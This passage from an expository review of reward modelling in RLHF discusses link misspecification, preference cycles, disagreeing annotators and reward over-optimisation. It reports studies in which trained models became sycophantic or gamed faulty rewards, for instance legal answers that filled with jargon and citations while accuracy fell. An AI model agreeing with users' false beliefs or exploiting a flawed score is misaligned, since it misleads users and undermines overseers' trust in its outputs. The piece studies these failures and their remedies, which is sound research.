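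Kallus tested the methods on simulated sets of 1,000 comparisons, varying the link. With the most extreme link, an answer that is better by 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 units wins about 51%, 75% or 99% of the time. The logistic formula converts these win rates into gaps of 0.04, 1.1 and 4.7. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the link moved further from logistic, DPO and ranking got worse, while profiled optimisation stayed roughly level. Orthogonalised optimisation had the highest reward throughout.

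Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on labels for 5,000 prompts, using another model's scores as the true reward. DPO again got worse as the link departed from the logistic, and his methods held up better. This time the ranking method was the most stable of his three, and the other two were noisy. Because each method was run only four times, Kallus says the results should be read qualitatively. They also can't show how far real annotators' choices depart from the logistic link.

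### When the fitted reward points the wrong way

An unknown link is a milder problem than preferences that no set of scores can fit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example involving sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Answers A and B agree with the user, while C and D correct the mistake.

| Answer | Starting probability | Fitted reward |
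|---|---|---|
| A (agrees) | 10% | −0.274 |
| B (agrees) | 50% | 0.024 |
| C (corrects) | 30% | 0.145 |
| D (corrects) | 10% | −0.281 |

In comparisons between agreeing answers (A and B) and correcting ones (C and D), 41.4% of people prefer A to C, 12.6% prefer A to D, 35.6% prefer B to C and 98% prefer B to D. Shapira and colleagues convert these shares into log-odds and average them, weighting each answer by how often the starting model writes it, which gives 0.316 in favour of agreement. Yet the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit all the comparisons are on average 0.066 lower for agreeing answers. Training on these rewards reduces the share of agreeing answers from 60% to 58% with λ = 1, and to 33% with λ = 0.1.

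The average log-odds are positive only because of the 98% preference for B over D, so the example is less clear-cut than it looks. If we average the percentages instead, agreement wins only 48% of the comparisons, so the fitted rewards match the vote. The conflict arises because the preferences form a cycle in which 98% prefer B to D, 94% prefer D to C, and 64% prefer C to B. Kallus's methods wouldn't remove the conflict, since no scores can reproduce a cycle under any increasing link function that gives equal scores a 50% choice probability. The reversal reduces sycophancy here, but the same numbers would increase it if A and B were the corrections.

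Shapira and colleagues prove that no reversal is possible if the preferences fit the assumed link exactly. If they fit only approximately, the average log-odds must be large enough relative to the errors in the predicted probabilities to rule out a reversal. The predictions must be very accurate when some preferences are one-sided. With shares as extreme as 98%, an average log-odds of 0.316 guarantees the direction only if the predictions are off by less than about 0.6 percentage points on average.

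Real reward models often reward sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question, and scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, increasing N in best-of-N selection made sycophantic answers more common, and on the others it made them rarer.

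### Pooling people who disagree

Reward models usually assume that all annotators share the same values. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows how this can favour a majority's mild preference over a minority's strong one. Suppose all users value answer B at 0.5, while 90% value answer A at 1 and the other 10% find A offensive and value it at −10. A wins 56% of the comparisons, so the pooled reward for A is 0.24 higher than for B, even though B's average value is 0.6 higher than A's. With λ = 0.1, a model that started with equal probabilities would write A about 11 times as often as B.

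The minority has little influence because a vote against A counts once, however strong the objection. *The Sign Estimator* also finds that the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes an alternative. But the average value is also open to question as a standard, because people whose choices are steadier will appear to care more.

Pooling can also change the order of the answers, and so affect best-of-N selection. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the pooled Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win, known as the Borda count. In a second example from *Direct Alignment*, half the users value A at 6 and B at 1, and the other half value A at 3 and B at 9. B wins 50.2% of the comparisons and has the higher average value. Adding an answer C that everyone values at 2 puts A first, because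 A beats C 86% of the time and B beats C only 63% of the time.

Developers can't fix this by identifying the groups from ordinary pairwise labels. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it also would if half ranked them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B. The compromise that nobody ranks last is B in the first population and C in the second. Developers can't tell the two populations apart if each person labels only one pair, but they could if each person ranked all three answers.

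The general result originally comes from Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They revised the paper in 2025, adding "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences" to its title, and published it in 2026. Raheja and Pochhi's survey credits the proof to Qin and colleagues, but its reference gives the title of this paper.

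Even for a single pair, a 50/50 split can mean several things. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that everyone might be choosing at random, people might be split into two firm camps, or nobody might have a preference and the form might force them to pick. These cases call for different responses. A developer might average out random choices, offer the two camps different answers, and ask the user for more information if nobody has a preference.

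Asking the same people twice would reveal firm camps, because their members would give the same answer both times. Comparing different annotators can't reveal them, since two annotators disagree half the time whether people are in firm camps, have no preference or choose inconsistently. A "no preference" option would then distinguish the last two cases. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated answers and "no preference" responses together identify all the quantities in their model. They confirmed this only on simulated data with 512 ordinary labels for each pair, whereas most pairs in real preference data have one.

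### Why optimisation finds overestimated rewards

Suppose a system chooses among 100 answers whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation to each. The answer with the highest learned reward scores about 3.5 above average, but its true reward is only about 1.8 above average. The rest is error, because an answer is more likely to come first if the reward model overestimates it.

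The true reward can fall if the errors are larger for some answers than for others. Annotators rarely see unusual answers, so the reward model has little evidence about them. A bad answer that the starting model writes one time in a million has a 98% chance of never appearing in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, which contains 20,000 answers. If the reward model scores it 2 units above the other answers, training with λ = 1 raises its frequency to about seven in a million. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by 485 million, and the trained model writes it 99.8% of the time.

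A few rare answers can therefore reverse the effect of training as the penalty gets weaker. The following example adapts a case from Shapira and colleagues to make the outcome harmful. Suppose every correcting answer has a learned reward of 1, while 1% of agreeing answers have a reward of 10 and the rest have 0. With λ = 10, training makes agreement less common because its average reward is only 0.1, so a test under this light training would suggest that the reward model is safe. With λ = 1, the rare answers dominate and agreement becomes much more common.

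*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) examines a small model in which the true rewards are known exactly. One faulty reward overrates rare, poor outputs. As the penalty weakens, the true reward of the best policy rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. Selecting the best of several samples raises the true reward to 0.68, but it falls to 0.10 as the number of samples grows. Another faulty reward has the same maximum error, but on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

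### Measured over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising but the true reward falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human annotators. The true reward at first rose with the square root of the divergence from the starting model, then declined. A 2024 study led by Rafael Rafailov found a similar pattern in DPO. Raheja and Pochhi report that over-optimisation can begin before DPO completes its first pass through the training data.

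The same pattern appears in recent systems trained on other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions and rewarded using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a different set of medical questions, the measure of true quality peaked at 31.2% around training step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the score that training optimised had risen to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, true quality fell by 22 points from its peak.

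*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger failure in legal reasoning. Training lowered accuracy on 320 held-out questions by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more like a lawyer's work even as their accuracy fell. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%.

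Both experiments show how optimisation exploits a faulty score, but not how common such faults are in preference data, because neither used a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) came closer to the usual procedure in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth, used it to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward that each smaller model could achieve.

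This peak grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula fitted the results with an R² of 0.992, but ln M fitted nearly as well, at 0.990. For the larger models, statistical tests favoured √(ln M). The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

A simple argument explains why more data help so slowly. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developers know nothing about the rest. If true rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of n answers is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. Even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the limit is 5.2 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 5.6 with three million. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 8%. The argument assumes that each answer's reward gives no information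 about the others, but a neural network can learn general features of good answers. The experimental fit is therefore more informative than the argument alone, although Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula on human preferences.

### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to use a pessimistic estimate, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward. Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, and answer C has an estimated reward of 1.5 with a standard error of 1. Subtracting two standard errors leaves A with 0.8 and C with −0.5, so the system chooses A. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that training on the ordinary estimate can fail where training on a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover good answers well enough. However, the pessimistic estimate also makes the system pass over some rare answers that really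 are better.

A milder correction replaces each estimate with the average true reward of answers that have the same evidence. This moves the estimates for poorly tested answers towards the overall mean. Aouad and colleagues use such a reward in their proofs and show that its expected value for the chosen answer equals the expected true reward. In the example with 100 answers, the correction would halve the winning score of 3.5, giving the right figure. But to calculate it, developers need to know how true rewards are distributed and how people choose between answers.

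Another way to detect uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and use their average or lowest score. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. If half the error variance is common to all the models, averaging five reduces the typical error by 23%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

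Staying close to the starting model also helps, as the one-in-a-million answer shows. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. If one in a thousand of 300,000 comparisons is relevant to a typical prompt, the divergence would be about ln 300 = 5.7, the same as from choosing the best of 800 answers. This is only a rough guide, because the theory doesn't determine the exact constant. Staying close also can't protect against an overrated answer that is already common, since the model can write it more often without moving far.

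The penalty works less well in DPO, which calculates it only from the answers in its training pairs. The probability of other answers can change without affecting the loss. Raheja and Pochhi describe a result by Song and colleagues that DPO needs data covering everything the trained model might write. Methods that generate new answers during training need data covering only what the best model would write, because they can apply the penalty to the answers the model produces. A hybrid method uses the existing comparisons for preferences and newly generated answers for the penalty.

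Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers. The bad answer that was missing from the original 10,000 comparisons would appear in nearly all the new ones, and annotators would soon rank it below the alternatives. In the next round of training, the model may then learn to give another overrated answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

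None of these remedies corrects a mistake that annotators make consistently. If they prefer answers that agree with a false belief, more comparisons reduce the reward model's uncertainty about that preference, and every member of an ensemble learns it. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for such answers just enough that training doesn't make them more common than they were in the starting model. They prove that this prevents the increase while changing the result of training as little as possible. In practice, the method requires a program that detects these answers, and training can still favour the ones it misses.
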